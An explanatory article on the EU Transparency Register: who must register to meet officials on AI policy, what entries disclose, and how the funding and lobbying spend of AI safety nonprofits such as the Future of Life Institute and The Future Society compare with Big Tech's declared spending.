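# The EU Transparency Register and AI safety lobbying

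## What is the EU Transparency Register, and who must be in it to meet Commission officials on AI?

The EU Transparency Register is a public online database of the organisations and people who try to influence European Union law and policy. The European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU run it together. The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how they work in practice. The Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, amend and pass those laws. An entry gives a lobbyist's name, aims, staff numbers and some financial information. The European Court of Auditors counted more than 12,000 entries at the end of 2022.

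Since 1 January 2025, organisations have had to join the Transparency Register before they can have a scheduled meeting about EU policy with a Commissioner, a member of a Commissioner's private office (a "cabinet") or a Commission manager at head of unit level or above. *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024), the Register's notice to lobbyists, states that unregistered organisations cannot have these meetings. The same rule applies to meetings about AI, whether the organisation is a technology company or a nonprofit such as the Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The rule has exceptions, and it does not cover staff below head of unit, who are most of the people working on a file day to day.

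### A "mandatory" register that nobody has to join

Parliament and the Commission set up the joint register in 2011 and revised its rules in 2014, when the Council joined as an observer. The Council became a full partner under the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), in force since 1 July 2021. The official title refers to a "mandatory transparency register", which is misleading because the Agreement binds only the three institutions and puts no general legal duty on lobbyists.

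The institutions agreed on "conditionality", which means that each closes certain contacts to anyone not on the register and chooses for itself which contacts those are. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials from the three institutions, describes registration as voluntary in general but mandatory for key lobbying activities. An organisation that never seeks the restricted contacts is allowed to lobby Brussels without registering.

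The Agreement officially calls lobbyists "interest representatives". The term covers any person, company, group or network, formal or informal, whose activities aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. It applies regardless of their nationality, their source of funding or whether they operate for profit. The activities include meetings and conferences, replies to consultations, grassroots campaigns, position papers, draft amendments, open letters and commissioned research.

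The exemptions matter more for AI than for less technical subjects, because officials need outsiders to explain the technology. The Agreement exempts anyone who answers a "direct and specific" request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. It also exempts individuals who act strictly in a personal capacity, and spontaneous or purely private encounters. The first exemption covers a nonprofit researcher who answers the Commission's question about how a particular safety test works, but the nonprofit needs an entry if the researcher asks for a meeting to argue that the test should be compulsory.

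Lawyers are also exempt when they represent clients in proceedings or advise them on compliance, as are employers and trade unions when they take part in formal EU dialogue. Governments, intergovernmental bodies, political parties and churches are mostly exempt too, but an office that a church creates to deal with the EU is not.

Everyone who registers accepts a sixteen-point code of conduct. Registrants must give their name and registration number when they deal with the institutions, say whom they work for, and keep their information complete and accurate. They must not use dishonesty or undue pressure to seek information or decisions. If a registrant hires someone else to lobby for it, both must be on the register.

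### Who could meet whom while the AI Act was under negotiation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on uses classed as high-risk, and sets rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for such models. The member states added some in their common position of December 2022, and Parliament went further in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy held up the final talks by arguing for self-regulation of the most capable models. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees the general-purpose rules. In April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) was preparing talks with Parliament on amendments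 to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

During the 2021–2023 negotiations, the Commission's 2018 code of conduct allowed Commissioners and their cabinets to meet interest representatives only if they were registered. The European Court of Auditors found that the same condition applied to the Secretary-General and the Directors-General, who head the Commission's departments. For directors and heads of unit, it was only a recommendation.

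But by 2022 the Commission had already written its proposal. Much of the fight over general-purpose AI took place in Parliament and the Council, where the conditions for meeting lobbyists were looser. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were advised, but not required, to meet only registered lobbyists. Until 1 November 2023, only committee chairs and the MEPs negotiating a given law had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Every MEP has had to since then, so the wider requirement covered about the last five weeks of the AI Act talks.

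In the Council, the condition covered the Secretary-General and Directors-General of its secretariat, who are civil servants. The governments made only a political declaration that each country's ambassador to the EU and deputy ambassador would meet only registered lobbyists while their country chaired the Council and during the six months before. In November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules, Spain held the chair and Belgium was next, so lobbyists for either side could meet the French, German and Italian ambassadors without being registered.

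### The rule since January 2025

On 4 December 2024 the Commission adopted two decisions that apply from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and their cabinets, who were already subject to the registration condition. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extends that condition to all "Commission staff holding management functions", including deputy directors-general, directors and heads of unit. According to Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules*, the MEP Daniel Freund said that 1,100 more officials would have to disclose their meetings.

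The decisions also changed what the Commission must publish about these meetings. Within two weeks of a meeting, it must publish the date, the place, the subject, and the names of the official and the interest representative. It must also publish minutes with the main points raised, the positions each side took and any conclusions. It does not publish the names of the lobbying organisation's staff, so readers can't tell who spoke for it.

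The definition of a meeting has also widened slightly. The Commission's 2014 rules defined a meeting as a "bilateral encounter", and the Commission did not count one-to-one phone calls. The 2024 text drops "bilateral" and covers any encounter that either side organises to discuss EU policy or legislation.

Parliament has been slower to adopt similar rules. A Bureau decision of the European Parliament (2025), dated 5 May 2025, put conditions on meetings with Parliament's managers. Since 1 September 2025, staff from team leaders upward have had to declare these meetings, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025). Rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft Parliament's position on a law, must now list the interest representatives whose input they used, under the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure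 concerning the declaration of input* (2025). MEPs can still meet anyone they like.

| Official | AI Act negotiations, 2021–2023 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners and their cabinets | Registered lobbyists only | Registered lobbyists only, with public minutes |
| Commission Secretary-General and Directors-General | Registered lobbyists only | Registered lobbyists only, with public minutes |
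| Commission deputy directors-general, directors, heads of unit | Recommendation | Registered lobbyists only, with public minutes |
| Other Commission staff | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| MEPs | Recommendation | Recommendation, with a duty to publish scheduled meetings |
| Parliament's managers | No condition | Registered lobbyists only |
| Council secretariat, Directors-General and above | Registered lobbyists only | Registered lobbyists only |
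| Member states' ambassadors to the EU | Registered lobbyists only around their country's presidency | Registered lobbyists only around their country's presidency |

Organisations must also be on the register to get their people access passes to Parliament, which issues 6,000 to 7,000 passes a year to lobbyists. The same requirement applies to speakers at Parliament's hearings, co-hosts of events on its premises, organisations that sit in the Commission's expert groups, and outside speakers at the Council secretariat's public events.

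Much lobbying can be done without registering. Emailing a head of unit doesn't count as a meeting, and neither replying to a public consultation nor publishing an open letter requires registration, although both are lobbying by the Agreement's own definition. The biggest gap is probably contact with policy officers, who rank below heads of unit and often write the first draft. For these contacts, Navarro and colleagues describe only a strong recommendation that Commission staff check whether a visitor is on the register. By contrast, Germany's lobbying law covers staff who work for members and senior officials of the federal parliament, on the assumption that a message to them will reach the people they work for.

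### What an entry must contain

The annexes to the European Union's 2021 Agreement set out the form. Every registrant gives:

- its address and legal form, the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations;
- its goals, its fields of interest, and the organisations to which it belongs or is affiliated;
- the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence;
- the number of people who lobby, each entered as 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a full-time job, which add up to a total in full-time equivalents;
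- any EU grants towards its running costs.

The names of people with passes to Parliament and the organisation's seats in Commission expert groups appear automatically.

The registrant then picks one of three descriptions of itself. This choice determines which financial questions it answers, and so what anyone can later find out about AI lobbying.

A company or trade association declares that it promotes its own interests or those of its members. It reports its estimated spending on EU lobbying in its last closed financial year as a bracket. The lowest bracket is under €10,000. Brackets are €100,000 wide for most of the range below €1 million, €250,000 wide between €1 million and €3 million, and €1 million wide near the top. The highest is "€10 million or more", so a company that spends €11 million and one that spends €30 million report the same bracket. The registrant must also name every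 lobbying firm it hires and give the cost of each, again in brackets. It does not have to give its total budget or say who finances it.

A consultancy or law firm that lobbies for others lists its clients and the revenue from each, in similar brackets.

An organisation that "does not represent commercial interests" reports its total budget for the last closed year and its main types of funding (such as grants, donations, public money and members' contributions), but gives no figure for lobbying costs. It must also name each contributor that gave both more than 10% of the total budget and more than €10,000, and state the amount. A group with a budget of €80,000 therefore does not have to name the donor of a €9,000 gift, even though the gift is more than 10% of its budget.

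Companies disclose their lobbying costs in the register, while nonprofits instead disclose their total budget and funding sources. A research group with an €8 million budget and one employee in Brussels will therefore report €8 million, which isn't comparable to a technology company's lobbying bracket. Under the 2014 rules, every registrant had to estimate its lobbying costs, so older versions of a nonprofit's entry can include a lobbying figure that the current one lacks.

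Registrants choose their own category, whatever their legal form. The auditors found that 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants that called themselves NGOs, platforms or networks had declared that they represented their own or their members' interests, and so disclosed no funders. Some of these declarations may well be accurate, since a network of clinics or universities does speak for its members. But a nonprofit that depends on one donor could make the same declaration and not disclose the donor. The auditors found no evidence that the secretariat had systematically checked these declarations for organisations that registered before the 2021 Agreement, though it must check them for new registrants.

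### An example: a small nonprofit and the AI Office

Suppose a nonprofit with a handful of staff wants the AI Office to demand stricter safety testing from developers of general-purpose models, and would like to meet the head of the unit that deals with AI safety. Its budget last year was €600,000, nearly all of it American money: €400,000 from a US foundation, €70,000 from one individual, €45,000 from a second foundation and the rest from small donations.

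The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so its heads of unit are managers under Decision 2024/3082 and may meet interest representatives only if they are registered. The nonprofit counts as an interest representative because it wants to influence how the EU implements a law. Its charitable status and American funding don't change that. No exemption applies, because the nonprofit requested a scheduled meeting to argue for a policy. If the unit had first written to ask a specific question, such as the failure rate of a certain test, the nonprofit could have met with it to answer without being registered.

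The organisation therefore applies to register, describing itself as non-commercial and naming the AI Act as the law it targets. One employee spends three quarters of her time on EU policy and the director spends a quarter of his, so it reports one full-time equivalent. It enters its total budget of €600,000. The threshold for naming funders is ten per cent of that, or €60,000, so it must name the first foundation and the individual donor and state how much each gave. The second foundation's €45,000 is below the threshold and appears only within the general category of grants.

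The secretariat then checks that the applicant exists, is eligible and has filled in the form properly, and activates the entry. Before 2021, the entry would have appeared online as soon as the nonprofit submitted the form. Once it has a registration number, the nonprofit can ask for its meeting. Registration is required for a meeting but doesn't guarantee one, so the head of unit may decline. If they meet, the minutes go online within two weeks, and a journalist or rival lobbyist can read that the group asked for stricter testing.

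The nonprofit must update its entry every year. If it forgets, the system sends reminders, then the secretariat suspends the entry and eventually removes it, and the nonprofit can no longer meet the head of unit.

### Who checks the entries

The secretariat consists of staff from the three institutions who also have other work. In 2022, their time on the register added up to only about ten full-time jobs. A management board of the institutions' three Secretaries-General oversees the secretariat.

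Anyone can complain about an entry within a year of an alleged breach. The complaint must be in writing, give the complainant's name, and include evidence that makes a breach reasonably probable. The registrant has 20 working days to respond. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within those 20 days, the case ends and the registrant stays on the register. For serious breaches, the secretariat can remove the entry, bar the organisation from registering again for 20 working days to two years, and publish the fact. A barred organisation can ask the management board for a review, and after that go to the EU's Court of Justice or to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies.

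The present Agreement cannot impose fines because it is not legislation. In Germany, a lobbyist who deliberately fails to register, or registers falsely, risks a fine of up to €50,000, and Irish law allows prison sentences.

A 2024 European Court of Auditors audit covering 2019 to 2022 concluded that the register provides useful information but has weaknesses that reduce its value. One is that few removals result from investigations. The secretariat removed 990 lobbyists a year on average, almost all because they had failed a quality check or missed the annual update. Only six removals followed a complaint and investigation, and only one of those lobbyists was barred from registering again. The auditors also found duplicate entries, inconsistent or incomplete financial data and blank mandatory fields. The Ombudsman had been harsher, finding maladministration because the secretariat had failed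 to carry out meaningful investigations, according to the auditors' press release in CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers*. She wanted the secretariat to check registrants' declarations against independent or public sources where necessary, according to *The Transparency Register*, a post by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

The auditors asked that officials from director level upwards meet only registered lobbyists. Since the audit, the Commission has applied this rule to officials one level below director as well, and the register's website has started showing MEPs' declared meetings. The secretariat has also adopted rules of procedure, according to the register's governance page.

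Progress on checking is harder to judge. The auditors wanted the secretariat to check every entry at least once in three years. Navarro and colleagues report that it checked 4,441 existing entries in 2024 and just over 1,800 in 2025 up to mid-November, when much of its work was on more than 6,000 checks of new applications. The total of about 6,200 checks on existing entries in nearly two years is somewhat behind the pace the auditors wanted, since the register already had over 12,000 entries in 2022.

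The Agreement itself has not changed. The institutions were due to review it by 2 July 2025. In November 2025 the Transparency Register published a high-level working group's papers, including a list of measures to consider "in the event of a review", a phrase that suggests the institutions are in no great hurry.

### The draft directive on lobbying for foreign governments

A separate law may soon put a legal duty on some lobbyists. In December 2023 the Commission proposed a directive on interest representation "on behalf of third countries", meaning states outside the EU. The member states agreed their position on it on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026), and will next negotiate with Parliament.

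Unlike the Transparency Register, the directive would rely on national registers that share information with one another. Those who lobby for a non-EU government would have to register in the EU country where they are established, and the country whose officials they lobby would enforce the rules. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026), the member states also want to remove the proposal's upper limits on penalties and let each country set its own.

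Whether a privately funded foreign nonprofit falls under these rules would depend on whom it lobbies for, not on whether its money comes from abroad. The nonprofit in the example above is funded with private American money and argues its own case, so it would not be covered. If the US government paid it to lobby in Brussels, it would very likely be covered. It is unclear whether the rules would cover nominally private bodies that a foreign state funds or steers. The proposal's first article, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*, refers to work for a "third country entity", a broader phrase than "government". The member states have been rewording some of the definitions, so the exact scope will depend on the talks with Parliament.

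## What have AI safety nonprofits disclosed about their funding and spending?

The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, two US nonprofits that lobbied on the AI Act, have published their staff numbers and details of their funding in the Transparency Register. The Future of Life Institute also reports spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, a figure nonprofits aren't asked to give. Most of its money probably comes from one cryptocurrency gift in 2021, although its latest filings list a foundation as the donor. Smaller safety groups have disclosed less, and at least one well-known research centre registered only after the AI Act negotiations ended.

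### The Future of Life Institute's register entry

The institute registered on 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and a week before the current register rules took effect. Non-commercial registrants have no lobbying budget field to fill in, so the institute's lobbying costs appear as "none declared", which readers could mistake for zero.

The Future of Life Institute reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy from January to December 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), which quotes the institute's register entry. The figure appears in a free-text box for extra information and includes staff salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. According to the same page, the entry lists six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time equivalents, and nobody with a current pass to Parliament.

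That is about €137,000 per full-time equivalent, a plausible amount for salaries plus an outside firm. The institute doesn't split the total between the two, and it is unclear whether the total includes events, travel or its AI Act website and newsletter. The total probably excludes grants to other groups that lobby in Brussels, since the institute's accounts list grants separately.

By May 2025 the entry listed seven high-level Commission meetings in nearly four years. This count excludes meetings with MEPs, two of whom declared four meetings with the institute in just over six weeks in early 2025. Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, met the institute on 4 February, 5 February and 20 March, according to MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), a page on a site that republishes MEPs' declared meetings. MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026) lists a meeting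 on 21 February with McNamara, who later became a rapporteur for the amendments to the Act.

The EU form asks which laws a registrant wants to influence, but a title such as "AI Act" doesn't show what the registrant wants from the law. The institute's filings in the lobby register of the German parliament (the Bundestag) are more informative. The Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) gives the institute's aim for the AI Act in June 2024 as the regulation of general-purpose models. The Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025) shows that a year later the institute wanted the code of practice for such models, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, to require assessment by qualified and independent third parties.

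The Future of Life Institute is open about seeking influence. In its *Annual Report 2024*, its leaders call the AI Act a milestone that they "helped shape through years of dedicated policy work".

### Musk, Buterin and the Lightcone Foundation

The Future of Life Institute lists gifts from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin on its *Finances* page, but not the amounts. Musk provided the seed money for its first programme of academic grants in AI safety, shortly after the institute was founded in 2014. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a much larger donation in 2021. The institute describes him as its largest donor "by far" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It also says it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would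 refuse. Jaan Tallinn, another past donor, does take part in decisions as one of five directors, under a conflict-of-interest policy that the institute has published online.

InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile that draws on US tax filings, values Buterin's cryptocurrency gift at $665.8 million. The institute's total revenue for 2021 was lower, at $549.5 million, probably because the cryptocurrency lost value before the institute sold it. Revenue in 2020 had been $482,479.

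The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show net assets of $537.1 million at the start of 2022 and $11.6 million at the end. During that year the institute gave $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on its investments.

At least some of the grants probably went to a related organisation that now funds the institute. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a fundraising site, mentions a grant of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but that date must be wrong if the accounts are correct, because the institute gave only $26.7 million in grants that year. Since Buterin's gift, 2022 is the only year in which the institute gave away enough to cover a grant of that size.

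Lightcone has since become almost the only donor to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from Lightcone, about 99% of revenue. The institute's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board. On its finances page, the institute writes that it did little fundraising in 2025 and met the shortfall from "our funds functioning as an endowment". Both accounts can be true if Lightcone holds the endowment that Buterin's gift created, which seems the most likely explanation.

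The lobby register requires organisations to name large contributors, and listing "Lightcone Foundation" satisfies that rule. But the name means little to a reader who doesn't know where Lightcone got its money. The finances page names Buterin but never mentions Lightcone. A reader needs both documents and the old accounts to trace the money between Buterin and Lightcone.

One of the Future of Life Institute's earlier figures in the EU register looks incomplete. According to InfluenceWatch's summary of the entry, the institute reported income of $624,714 for 2023, including $600,000 from one individual, and explained that Buterin's donation covered the rest of its deficit. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* list donations of $4,874,714 for the same year. The difference, exactly $4.25 million, equals the value of the investments the institute received as gifts in 2023, so the institute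 seems to have counted only cash in the EU register.

The accounts don't identify who donated the investments. A similar donation in 2024, worth $21.05 million, matches a gift from Lightcone that the institute declared in Germany. If Lightcone also made the 2023 donation, the institute may have thought of it as a withdrawal from its own endowment. But Lightcone is a separate organisation, and $4.25 million was about a quarter of the institute's spending that year, far above the 10% threshold for naming a contributor. InfluenceWatch may have left something out of its summary.

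### Why the institute's totals differ

The institute's published totals range from zero to $46.2 million. They all refer to the same legal entity, a nonprofit incorporated in Pennsylvania, but cover different years and activities.

| Period | Amount | What it measures | Where the institute reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16.3 million | All spending worldwide | Accounts |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | All spending worldwide | Accounts |
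| 2024 | €446,619 | EU advocacy | EU register |
| 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | Lobbying of Germany's parliament and government | German register |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | All spending worldwide | Accounts and finances page |
| 2025 | €0 | Lobbying of Germany's parliament and government | German register |

EU advocacy was therefore a little under 3% of what the institute spent in 2024. Of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025, 58% was grants to charities. Media and outreach cost $5.8 million, three times as much as the year before, and staff cost $5.0 million. These figures exclude spending by the institute's sister organisations, such as Future of Life Europe and the Future of Life Foundation, which the accounts treat as separate bodies.

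Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, which summarises the institute's 2024 US tax filing, puts that year's grants at $6.3 million. The audited accounts put them at $7.3 million, another small discrepancy. The accounts count a grant once the institute has promised it unconditionally, so if the tax form counts payments instead, its total could easily be lower.

Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* adds up the institute's US lobbying filings to about $450,000 through March 2026. This total is easy to confuse with the EU figure because the two numbers are nearly the same and the firm the institute hired for its US lobbying, Dentons US LLP, shares a name with the Brussels consultancy.

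The German zero for 2025 is harder to explain. In the Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the institute declared spending of €40,001 to €50,000 for 2024 but only 0.08 full-time equivalents, or about four weeks of one person's time, so much of the money probably went on something other than salaries. In the Bundestag's updated version of June 2026, both figures for 2025 are zero. Yet in August 2025 the consultancy FTI Consulting registered the institute as a client and named two staff for the work. FTI was to follow the German debate on autonomous weapons and set up meetings with members of parliament and ministry staff, according to the Bundestag's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2025). The institute may have paid for this work in 2024, classed it as something other than lobbying, or made a mistake.

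Unlike the institute's finances page, the German register names Lightcone. It shows gifts from the foundation of about €20.2 million for 2024 and €38.5 million for 2025.

### The Future Society's entry

The Future Society, which works on AI governance and has its head office in Boston, joined the Transparency Register in September 2018, long before there was an AI Act to lobby on. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), an archived copy of its entry on a site that lobbying watchdogs run, gives a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023. Five contributors supplied almost all of it:

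- DALHAP Investments Limited, €750,000
- Silicon Valley Community Foundation, €377,000
- Future of Life Institute, €365,000
- Laidir Foundation, €274,000
- Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, €155,000

The Future Society only had to name contributors above a threshold of 10% of its budget, or about €199,000. The McGovern Foundation's contribution was below that threshold, so The Future Society named it voluntarily.

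The Future Society also volunteered some information about its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. Foundations, law firms, companies and others sponsor the event. Each sponsorship package is worth about 1% of the budget, and together they bring in 10 to 12.5% of yearly revenue. The entry doesn't name the sponsors, including the companies, and the rules didn't require it to, because each gives far less than the threshold.

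Four people at The Future Society, from the executive director to an analyst, spent part of their time on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time staff in total. Its register entry lists the files they worked on: the AI Act, a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and the code of practice for general-purpose models. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society didn't volunteer an estimate of its lobbying costs.

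LobbyFacts lists seven high-level meetings, but it counts a conversation about strategic foresight on 24 August 2022 twice. It warns that this can happen when the Commission edits a record. Of the six distinct meetings, five were about the AI Act. Four of these were with the same official, Werner Stengg, whom the records place in the cabinets of two Commissioners.

The Future Society spoke to Stengg on 6 October 2023, to a member of Commissioner Thierry Breton's cabinet on 23 November and to Stengg again on 30 November. The last two conversations took place about a week or two before the final deal, while France, Germany and Italy were holding up the talks over general-purpose AI. The records give only a subject line for each conversation, so they don't show what The Future Society asked for. Under the 2025 rules, the Commission would have to publish minutes of similar meetings.

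The Future Society's entry includes €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute. This money went toward The Future Society's whole budget, so there is no way to tell how much of it paid for work on the AI Act. Adding the two groups' budgets together would count it twice.

### Groups that registered late, or seem not to have registered

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began at Oxford University, registered in May 2024. By then negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and attention was moving to how the Commission would apply it. Registering late isn't a breach in itself, because a research group that published papers and never sought a meeting with senior Commission officials did not need to register during the negotiations.

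A newly registered group may also be able to delay disclosing its finances. DeSmog's *Orbán-Backed Think Tank Breached Lobbying Rules, Claims EU Watchdog* (2025) reports that MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, claimed an exemption from giving financial figures for its first two years on the register. A watchdog claimed that the think tank had broken lobbying rules. If the exemption works as MCC Brussels described it, a safety group that registered in 2024 could have kept its funders out of the register until 2026.

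It is hard to prove that a group never registered. In McNamara's list, MP of the Week marks two safety groups as "not in register". Pour Demain Europe, a think tank, met him about the code of practice in March 2025, and "Safer-AI" met him that November. But the site marks SaferAI, without the hyphen, as registered in Benifei's list two months earlier. The same problem affects companies, and the site marks "Open ai" as unregistered although OpenAI has an entry.

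This happens because MEPs often type a name that differs from the official one. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) cites the organisation's own office as an example, which MEPs have logged under several names. The label is therefore weak evidence that Pour Demain Europe was unregistered. Even if it was, the meeting broke no rule, because MEPs may meet unregistered lobbyists.

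Funding can also be absent from a register when a funder pays an organisation's staff directly, because the money may never enter the organisation's budget and the organisation would then have nothing to declare. SaferAI develops methods for assessing and managing AI risks. Its executive director, Siméon Campos, was at one point drawing no salary and living on other grants, according to a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects.

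ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, joined the German register in January 2026. Its entry (Bundestag, 2026) shows no lobbying expenses for February to December 2025 and between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations, all from an organisation called Secure Future Research. As with Lightcone, the entry does not identify who is behind the organisation.

### Is there a shared norm of openness?

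AI safety groups that lobby in Brussels commonly register and name their main funders, though the rules require most of this. Groups vary a lot in how far they go beyond the requirements.

The Future of Life Institute discloses the most. Its estimate of EU advocacy costs is valuable because, as Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* points out, nonprofits spend a "mere fraction" of their total budgets on EU lobbying. The institute also prints its registration number on its AI Act website (Future of Life Institute, *About us*) and in the description of its newsletter's audio edition (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*). The code of conduct requires the number only in dealings with the EU institutions. Printing it more widely takes almost no effort and helps readers who might otherwise take the site for a neutral guide to the law.

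The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies, names its early backers in its *Funding principles* as the Dreamery Foundation, through which the centre's co-founder Steven Schuurman gives, and the Tanka Foundation. Together they cover its baseline costs for five years. The centre refuses "primary funding" from governments or corporations, but this leaves room for smaller sums. The Future of Life Institute refuses all money from governments and AI companies. The Future Society accepts companies as conference sponsors.

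The groups generally say roughly who funds them, but they have no common standard for how much detail to give or whose money to refuse. They also tend to disclose less where the law doesn't require it. In the United States, Public First Action, an AI safety group that wants AI companies to be more transparent, has passed at least $5.5 million to political committees that spend on elections, and has kept its own donors anonymous. US law allows this, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls it ironic.

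## How does their spending compare with that of big technology companies?

Meta declares spending at least €10 million a year on EU lobbying, about 22 times the €446,619 that the Future of Life Institute reported for 2024. The whole digital industry declares about €151 million. Technology companies also meet senior officials far more often than AI safety groups do. The companies probably weakened the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but despite their larger budgets they couldn't keep those rules out of the law.

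### What the industry declares

Most figures for tech lobbying in Brussels come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that run LobbyFacts together and want the EU to shield its lawmakers from Big Tech. They add up the spending that companies and trade associations declare in the Transparency Register. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) puts their totals for the digital industry at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The number of lobbyists rose from 699 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 890 in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*), more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

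According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, the two groups used the bottom of each declared bracket for the 2025 study, except in the lowest bracket, where they counted €5,000. Their total is therefore towards the low end of the range companies declared.

Part of the growth comes from new registrants. The 2021 study covered 612 organisations (Social Europe, *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field*, 2021), and the 2025 study covered 733 (TechCentral.ie, 2025). But the average organisation also declared more, about €206,000, up from €158,000 four years earlier. Ten organisations accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Most are US companies, though the list also includes the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica and the trade association Digital Europe.

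In June 2026, eight months after publishing the €151 million figure, the same two groups published a much lower one for tech, €73 million. It is lower because the newer study, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), ranks the biggest spenders in every industry and leaves out anyone who declares less than €1 million. Only 23 tech companies and associations meet that threshold. The hundreds of smaller ones left out together made up roughly half of the €151 million. Declared spending has risen among those that remain, with Amazon now at €9 million and Apple at €8 million.

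The groups believe that companies under-report their spending, which would make the totals too low. The corrections so far give this little support. After the groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's secretariat got registrants from all industries to change figures worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was added spending, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. For the 2026 ranking, LobbyControl and its partner excluded 16 more entries as implausibly high, mostly from organisations little known in Brussels. Well-known companies' declarations are probably more reliable, but nobody audits them.

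### Setting €446,619 beside these totals

€446,619 is about 0.3% of €151 million and about 4.5% of €10 million. The table also includes a combined figure for the five largest US companies, from *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group.

| Compared with | Declared EU lobbying | The institute's €446,619 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry, 2025 study | €151 million | 0.3% |
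| 23 biggest tech registrants, 2026 study | €73 million | 0.6% |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | Over €35 million | Under 1.3% |
| Meta | €10 million or more | 4.5% or less |
| Average digital organisation, 2025 study | About €206,000 | About 217% |

The Future of Life Institute is a fairly large lobbyist by Brussels standards, though it spends far less than Meta. It spends about twice as much as the average tech registrant. Without the ten biggest spenders, that average falls to about €141,000, less than a third of the institute's figure.

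The gap in staff numbers is similar. The institute has 3.25 full-time equivalents, about 0.4% of the industry's 890. Spending per lobbyist is much closer, at roughly €137,000 for the institute and €170,000 for the industry, so the institute spends less mostly because it has fewer lobbyists.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that companies lobby on many laws at once. Meta's €10 million also pays for work on privacy, online advertising, content moderation and competition, and the register doesn't show how much went on AI, whereas the institute spends nearly all of its money on AI. If a tenth of the industry's spending concerned AI, the institute's share of the total would still be only about 3%. At the same proportion, Meta would spend €1 million on AI lobbying, a little over twice what the institute spends. The institute therefore spends far less than the whole industry under almost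 any assumption, but the gap with a single company may be much narrower than 22 to 1.

Meta's spending bracket has no upper limit, so the industry total could understate actual spending. However, the total may count some money twice if a company includes its trade association fees in its own costs and the association declares the same money.

The nonprofit figure of €446,619 is one organisation's voluntary estimate. The Future Society gives no lobbying figure, but its total budget for 2023 was about €1.99 million. Even if it had spent all of that on lobbying in Brussels, which it certainly didn't, the two groups together would have spent about €2.4 million, or 1.6% of the industry's total. A full count would also need figures for the smaller groups, which haven't published any.

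The institute's estimate also excludes its media campaigns and its grants to other organisations, which may include some of its most effective work. The institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, was front-page news in Europe while Parliament was writing its position. There is no way to tell how much of the institute's worldwide media budget was spent on reaching European lawmakers.

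The register also misses some of the channels that help companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, the US government sent European policymakers suggested edits to the AI Act in August 2023. One edit would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. Governments are exempt from registration, so this support for the companies' position isn't included in any declared lobbying budget.

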